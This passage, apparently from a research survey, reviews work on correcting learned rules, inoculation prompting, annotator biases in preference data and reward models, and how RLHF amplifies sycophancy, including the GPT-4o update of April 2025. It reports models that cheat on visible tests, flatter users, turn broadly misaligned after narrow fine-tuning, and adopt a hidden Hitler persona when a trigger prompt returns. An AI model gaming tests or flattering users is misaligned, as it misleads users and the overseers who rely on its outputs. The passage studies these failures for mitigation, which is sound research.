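$$(k+1)d + k$$

mistakes. With d = 10 and five errors, that is 65 mistakes instead of 10. For some sets of teachers, no learner can do much better, and at least 53 mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case. With labels alone, the cost of errors grows much more slowly. The difference arises because a mislabeled case stays in the learner's memory. The learner can use it to justify later predictions, and the features that the teacher names in reply then reveal nothing. Other sets of teachers are less sensitive to errors, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open what makes the difference.

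### Correcting the model's reasons

A person can also look at which properties a model relies on and reject the wrong ones. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) built a system in which users judge features instead of cases. In their medical example, the concept is "anxiety" and the features are entries in patients' records. The user starts with one feature that belongs to the concept, and the system proposes more. An entry for insomnia might help predict a patient's psychiatric treatment, but a user would reject it because insomnia isn't anxiety.

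After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones in 78% of cases for psychiatric records and 71% for restaurant reviews. A learner that asked for labels on cases instead reached 60% and 61%. For restaurant atmosphere, it gave high weight to "cozy" and "comfortable" but also to "garbage" and "receipt". Using only approved features lowered accuracy in predicting whether a restaurant had good ratings to 78%, compared with 94% for a model that could use any word. The simulated users always answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how well people judge features.

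Explanation correction extends this idea to models that have no readable list of features. The model indicates which parts of an input influenced its output, for instance by highlighting words or areas of an image, and the person marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered. Bar Oz and colleagues cite work by Teso and Kersting (2019) in which users correct a model's explanations in this way. One way to train on such a correction is to add a penalty for the influence of the marked property. In the example with honesty and length, the model would minimize

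$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda b^2$$

All the combinations with a + b = 2 have the same prediction error, so even a small penalty λ makes b = 0 the best solution, without any new comparisons. This works only if the explanation is accurate and the person notices the problem it reveals. Tien and colleagues found their robot's reliance on speed with a map of which inputs influenced the reward. The feeding task would be harder to correct because the reward should depend partly on the spoon's position, and penalizing that influence would remove the good part of the reward along with the bad.

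### Inoculation prompting

The methods described so far change the information that hints give about the intended rule. Inoculation prompting leaves the example responses unchanged and adds an instruction to show the *unwanted* trait. Two groups published the technique in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained without any instruction, the model learned both traits and used them on unrelated questions too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the resulting model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, the resulting model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

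The technique also worked when the traits came from different examples. A model trained on a half-Spanish, half-French dataset answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

In experiments on emergent misalignment, a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on three data sets. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheat on tasks, and the third contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each data set.

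Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other settings. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings in training but low ratings in the test. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the false pattern would have caused. In another setting, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. The technique also reduced flattery in a math task and, with four of five instructions, harassment in replies to online posts.

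Both groups suggest a similar mechanism, in which training changes a model more when the model was unlikely to produce the examples itself. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish with probability p. In a simple two-way choice between languages, each Spanish example raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. Without an instruction to use Spanish, p might be 1%, which makes that factor 0.99. With the instruction, p might be 95%, and the factor is only 0.05. Training then does little to make the model favor Spanish, but the model still learns to write in capitals because the instruction doesn't account for them.

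Unlike a contrasting pair, the instruction doesn't rule out "always answer in Spanish", which still fits every training example. It adds a rule that is closer to what the model already does, "answer in Spanish when told to", and relies on training to favor the rule that requires less change.

Several results support this account. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction works only if it describes the trait. A nearly identical instruction that described ordinary coding had no effect on misalignment. They also taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked much less well with Alice, who writes in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.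 The account is probably incomplete, though, because in the fifth case none of the instructions got the model to cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards.

Inoculation's limits follow partly from how it works. The trainer has to know the unwanted trait in advance and find an instruction that works, and small changes in wording matter. In the math task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues, longer training weakened the effect. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when someone asked them to. Tan and colleagues report that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well.

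Both papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues later applied the technique to reinforcement learning at Anthropic. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%.

The most serious limit is that the trait can return. Every training example contained the instruction, so the data doesn't show how different a prompt must be before the trait should stop appearing. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a set that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, in an unusual format. Asked for their name in that format, these models identified as Hitler 31% of the time. When the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the test prompt also included that instruction, the rate was close to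 100%. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied greatly between models.

A prompt's resemblance to the training prompt therefore seems to trigger the trait more than its meaning does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behavior when it produces internal activity in the network closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording. Replacing the instruction with an invented word doesn't solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every test prompt containing the new word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

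Training on the model's own responses helps some models. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written under the inoculation prompt, similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered harmful answers. The exact training prompt still triggered them in 11.6% of cases, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers.

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attach it with its weights frozen while the model learns the task, and then remove it. This also works for traits that no instruction can draw out, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it. The simplest version left far fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the wanted trait. Results across the nine setups varied too much to show how large the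 overall improvement is.

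## How do annotators' biases enter preference data and reward models?

Occasional misclicks by annotators add noise that averages out with enough labels, but a bias shifts many choices in the same direction. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best if it gives the longer answer an extra ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. More labels from the same annotators would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

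A preference for longer answers is a bias only if length isn't part of what the annotators should be judging. Longer answers often contain more information, so it can be hard to tell how much of the preference is a mistake.

### Who the annotators are and what they are asked

Annotators' beliefs and backgrounds have a well-established effect on their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews several such findings. One is that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which texts they labeled as toxic. Another is that language datasets and models aligned disproportionately with the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

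Annotators also differ in what they prefer when comparing chatbot responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) estimated how strongly individual annotators in the Community Alignment dataset responded to different properties. The annotators disagreed most about format. Most preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

Much less is known about the effect of instructions. Some instructions specify a particular preference. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) told annotators to penalize responses in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. Others leave more to interpretation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, but this argument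 doesn't measure how often such differences occur. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the effect of instructions on annotators' judgments among the questions that still need empirical work.

One experiment comes close to measuring how annotators' instructions affect a reward model. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half the comparisons record which response annotators judged more helpful and honest, and the other half record which they judged more harmless. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a reward model on each half and tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and the model trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The two halves contain different comparisons,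 so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

Identical instructions don't guarantee similar data. Annotators for two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. Movva and colleagues explain that a dataset can measure a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way.

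### Unstable judgments and working conditions

Some choices don't reflect a settled preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. Because choices marked "slightly better" were especially unstable, the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

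In their analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were pure noise, removing these annotators would have changed little on average, so they leaned in a particular direction. Consistency checks also won't catch someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so answers a different question from the one intended.

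Fatigue and distress could give many annotators the same bias, but nobody has shown this in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain come to favor responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and are slow to move on to advice. They propose a way to test for this but have no measurements of their own.

If a share *f* of annotations come from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a response by *δ*, the overall probability rises by *fδ*. In one of their illustrations, *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 percentage points. Annotators who would have split evenly on a pair then split 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting response, and the reward model scores that response about 0.12 points higher than the other.

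This shift persists even if each annotator's state is independent of the others'. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to estimate. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are only as informative as about 48 independent judgments. These numbers are also illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

The proposed audit compares publicly available models' answers to prompts about distress or loneliness with their answers to neutral questions. General training for a warm tone should make both sets of answers warmer, while the suspected bias should appear mainly in answers about distress or loneliness. This pattern would not be conclusive, because a company's deliberate design choices could also produce it. A more direct test would check whether annotators' preferences change as they see more disturbing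 material, but that requires the companies' records. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is little about people who rank chatbot responses.

### Tastes for length, format and agreement

Researchers have measured tastes for particular kinds of response much more thoroughly. Movva and colleagues estimated how much more or less often a response wins when it has a given property and its length is held constant. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points:

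| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | direct and on topic | +36 |
| Community Alignment | paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
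| Reddit | anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Preferences sometimes conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix these datasets may therefore be training a reward model on contradictory preferences.

These figures are correlations and can be misread. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left of center. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of the environment, even in responses to prompts where the environment is relevant.

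Evidence is mixed on whether annotators favor responses that agree with or flatter the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data in which annotators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. When researchers later rewrote responses to be more flattering, changing as little else as possible, people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

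### When a reward model exaggerates its data

That experiment comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the property, then rewrite the result back to normal. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that property. Three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data.

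On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated property (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models clearly favored it (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. They were closest to people on lists, which people also liked.

To trace these preferences to the data, the researchers examined 2,500 training examples. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. But in the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people's preference for it was weaker than in the training data. Annotators had probably chosen responses with jargon for their other good qualities, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon too. A reward model can therefore exaggerate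 a pattern in its data that its annotators would not endorse.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a version of the contrasting pair as a remedy. They took pairs in which neither response had the property, added it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less, so penalizing these properties increased the disagreement. The study covers only single English questions, and rewriting a response may make a property more noticeable than it would be in ordinary text.

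### Biases in stronger reward models

Newer reward models still have such biases, though not always in the same direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top-ranked one on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. To test for length bias, they used school math problems and compared each wrong answer with a short correct answer and with a correct answer more than twice as long. An older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and more often scored the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long.

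All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hesitant one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The position of an answer in a list also affected the models' preferences. The test for agreement with the user included only questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

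Fein and colleagues also found that reward models are biased toward or against the styles of particular language models. For each response, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. A response can therefore score higher partly because it resembles the writing of a favored model. They suggest that this bias comes from AI-written responses in the reward models' training data. If so, it needn't reflect the annotators' tastes.

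Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. The researchers compared a reward model's internal activity on different kinds of answers, for example hesitant and direct ones, and removed the component that differed. This reduced the biases about length and hesitation, and in some models the bias about position. It didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because the same component also helps the model when the user is right. The tests mostly used tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended conversation.

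### What pooling does when annotators disagree

A single reward model can also misrepresent its annotators when none of them is biased. Suppose 60% rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If each pair is equally likely to come up, the results are:

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
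| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to everything else. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that annotators choose A over B 42% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have come first. A method that chooses which pairs to compare can therefore change the ranking even when annotators' preferences stay the same.

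Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. It might be who the annotator is, which instructions they got or how tired they were. If pairs are drawn uniformly and there is enough data, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

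$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible responses, and each probability is an average over the hidden context. Ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by expected wins.

This may be a reasonable compromise, since B is nobody's last choice, but it ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. If 80% lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, showing it benefits students by 3.2 points on average but still loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

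Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favor A claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, B's expected wins would fall to 0.8, and A would come first with 1.2.

Dropping annotators who disagree with the rest is a poor remedy for bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three annotations of each pair that agree most with one another. This removes careless answers, but it may also remove a minority's real preference, and it leaves any bias that most annotators share.

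Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF favored the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The rate fell to 13.4% with one version of the new model when responses were compared by the low end of their range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

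### Estimating the bias

If the developers know which property annotators favor, they can estimate the bias as part of training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number per annotator to the preference formula. Let g be 1 for a response with the property and 0 for one without it, and let β be annotator k's bias toward it:

$$P_k(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(a) - r(b) + \beta_k (g(a) - g(b))\right)}}$$

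With a β of 1, the annotator chooses the response with the property 73% of the time when both responses are equally good. Training fits the β values together with the policy, so part of a choice can be attributed to the annotator's bias instead of the response's quality.

Developers can estimate from the choices how much annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they share. Suppose length has no real value, but one annotator favors long responses by 0.5 points and another by 1.5. They would make the same choices if length were worth 1 point and their biases were −0.5 and 0.5. Developers therefore have to decide how common a property, such as being long, should be in the model's responses. By default, BA-DPO keeps it about as common as in the starting model, so it also keeps any bias that model already has.

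Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO using sixty simulated annotators with known biases and responses signed with names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. The 0.5-billion-parameter starting model chose a woman's name 50% of the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, while BA-DPO raised it to only 54 to 55%. Across the gender and race comparisons and two models, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused.

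They then used real data from 227 annotators, who favored longer responses. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. It isn't clear how much of the increase a correction should remove, because some questions deserve longer answers. An existing correction for length removed 77 to 89% of the increase, but the resulting models favored the shorter response when lengths clearly differed.

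A single bias parameter for all annotators worked about as well as a separate one for each. The policy doesn't receive the annotator's identity, so only the bias that annotators share can affect it. In the simulation, the separate parameters accurately identified individual biases, which could help developers find biased annotators.

The method corrects only properties that the developers name and that a program can detect in a response. When they named only one of the two biases in the simulated data, the method left the other in place and only partly corrected the first.

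### Describing a dataset's preferences in words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) is an early method for finding preferences that nobody has specified in advance, which can help developers notice biases. A language model proposes principles that might explain individual comparisons, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each remaining principle predicts the annotators' choices and keeps the best ones as a short list, or constitution.

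To test a constitution, researchers check whether a language model that follows it makes the same choices as the annotators. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human comparisons, so that the worse response always counted as preferred. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs when it followed constitutions derived from only 65 pairs, and 27% without a constitution. But different constitutions can fit the same choices, so one that reproduces the annotators' choices doesn't necessarily describe their actual reasoning.

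Movva and colleagues start from the responses instead. They represent the difference between two responses as a list of numbers and train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model then puts each feature into words, based on response pairs where the feature is strong. The researchers check which features predict the annotators' choices only after these steps, so they can see what a dataset can measure before they pay anyone to label it.

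Across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss a good part of what predicts annotators' choices. In one dataset where some annotators had explained their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals.

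Movva and colleagues used that finding to correct the data by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which users had most clearly favored unsafe content over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe response in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model trained on the corrected data did so in 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. This correction overrides the annotators' choices, so developers must be able to justify it.

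Annotators can also correct a mistaken description. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people chose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, the system showed them in plain language what it would infer about their preferences, and they could reject or change those inferences. For example, someone who chose a film for its plot could immediately reject the inference that they chose it for its emotional depth. In two experiments with about 450 people each, these edits improved predictions of later choices, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

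## When does training enlarge an annotator bias?

A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the policy trained on it. For example, if the reward model gives long answers 0.4 extra points, the policy's answers may become slightly longer or much longer, depending on how strongly training optimizes for the score.

Much of the research on this question concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic.

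### How optimization reweights responses

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Some of the model's possible responses agree, while others correct the mistake. The policy that best balances high rewards against staying close to the base policy, which is the model before RLHF, gives each response y the probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

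Here r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, so a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy. Z is the average of the weight e^{βr} under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let g be 1 for responses with some trait, such as agreement, and 0 for the rest, and let w be the weight e^{βr}. The trait's frequency under the new policy is E[gw]/E[w], where both averages are over the base policy's responses. Subtracting its old frequency gives

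$$\frac{E[gw]}{E[w]} - E[g] = \frac{E[gw] - E[g]\,E[w]}{E[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g, w)}{E[w]}$$

E[w] is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight, whatever the reason for the correlation. If annotators prefer agreeing responses only because those responses are warmer, optimization still makes agreement more common.

Now suppose that the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing response scores 0.5 points higher than every correction. With a β of 2, each agreeing response gains a factor of e^{2 × 0.5}, or about 2.72, relative to the corrections. The odds of agreement rise from 0.43 to 1.16, which is a probability of 54%. The table shows the result for other values of β and for a model that starts at 1%:

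| β | Model that starts at 30% | Model that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 84% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues express this with the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate. The factor is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. But the last row shows that a low starting rate protects a model only if optimization isn't too strong.

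A few very highly rewarded responses can also reverse the direction that average rewards predict. Suppose that agreeing responses always score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. Corrections average only 0.25, so weak optimization favors agreement, which rises from 30% to 33% at a β of 0.25. But a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward, so at a β of 1 the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and agreement falls to 12%. Likewise, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

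### Choosing the best of N samples

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, Shapira and colleagues proved a parallel result. Let U be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. The frequency of the trait then changes by

$$N \cdot \text{Cov}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

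If the model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response outscores every correction, the chosen response is a correction only when all N samples are corrections. Agreement rises to 51% with two samples, 76% with four and more than 99% with sixteen. Only the ranking affects the choice, so these figures would be the same whether the score gap were 0.01 points or 10.

Rare excellent responses can also reverse the direction of the effect here. In the example with a few corrections that score 5, agreement rises to 67% with four samples but falls to 10% with 64, because 64 samples usually include at least one of those corrections.

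### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

In this theory, the reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Let P be the probability that annotators choose the agreeing response in such a pair. Shapira and colleagues measure the annotators' bias as the average log-odds over these pairs:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there is unlimited data, B equals the gap between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. Annotators who chose the agreeing response 62% of the time in every comparison between the two would produce a gap of 0.5 points. The same gap raised agreement from 30% to 54% in the first example.

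Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. If 90% of them win 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09. When choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, B and the reward gap can even have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

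The bias favors the user's opinion rather than one side of an issue, so a dataset can contain it even if it covers both sides equally. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that training could similarly amplify a bias caused by annotators' strain, but this is also untested.

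In real preference data, people favor responses that agree with the user only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. It then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

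Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the choice of dataset could determine whether training increases sycophancy. Even a justified preference could lead to sycophancy if the reward model learned to favor agreement in general.

### What the experiments tested

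To see how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from several benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others they replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

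Correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%. That share was similar across reward models and benchmarks, and slightly higher for "Are you sure?"

The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimization. They sampled responses from a different model and kept the response with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap had favored agreement, and less often on the others. They also found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

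These results support the part of the theory that links rewards to behavior, though the size of the gaps is uncertain. The two instructions may have produced different styles, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone, so the reward models may partly have favored an encouraging tone. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one in which the user guesses the model's favorite color. The link between annotators' choices and the reward gap remains theoretical, because the experiments didn't measure B for any group of annotators.

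### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. If m₁ is the average weight of agreeing responses under the base policy and m₀ that of corrections, the smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from growing is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first example, the penalty is 0.5 points, equal to the gap, and agreement stays at 30%. If optimization would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero. They proved that among all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty keeps the relative probabilities of any two corrections, so it doesn't disturb what the reward model has learned about which correction is better.

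The penalty doesn't reduce the 30% that was already there. It also requires a detector that recognizes agreement, and training has to apply the penalty only where the user is wrong. Users often imply their opinions, which makes soft agreement hard to tell from neutrality, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that prevents growth on average.

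They did not train a model with the penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is not yet known whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

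The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favor more agreeable responses. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a repost of the company's first statement, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

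The theory shows how changing the mix of signals could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores agreement 0.5 points lower than correction, and user ratings score it 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward favors correction by 0.3 points. If its share falls to 40%, the reward favors agreement by 0.1 points, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish its weights. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

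OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and its automated tests looked good. A small user trial also went well, but such trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

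### Sycophancy without biased annotators

Training stages other than reward optimization can also make a model sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to release. Models that had only been pretrained already leaned toward an answer suggested in the question, and they leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger.

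The pattern was different when users objected to a correct answer. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave them up more often than its pretrained counterpart, including those trained only by supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced this behavior in the Tülu 3 models but increased it in OLMo 2. The theorem is compatible with both results because it describes only how optimization changes a model's starting rate.

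The bias can also come from the models that write the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. Under pressure, the model gave up 12% of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Nearly half of its preference pairs were made without an annotator or judge. In these pairs, as in DeltaQwen, a large model's response was counted as better than a small model's.

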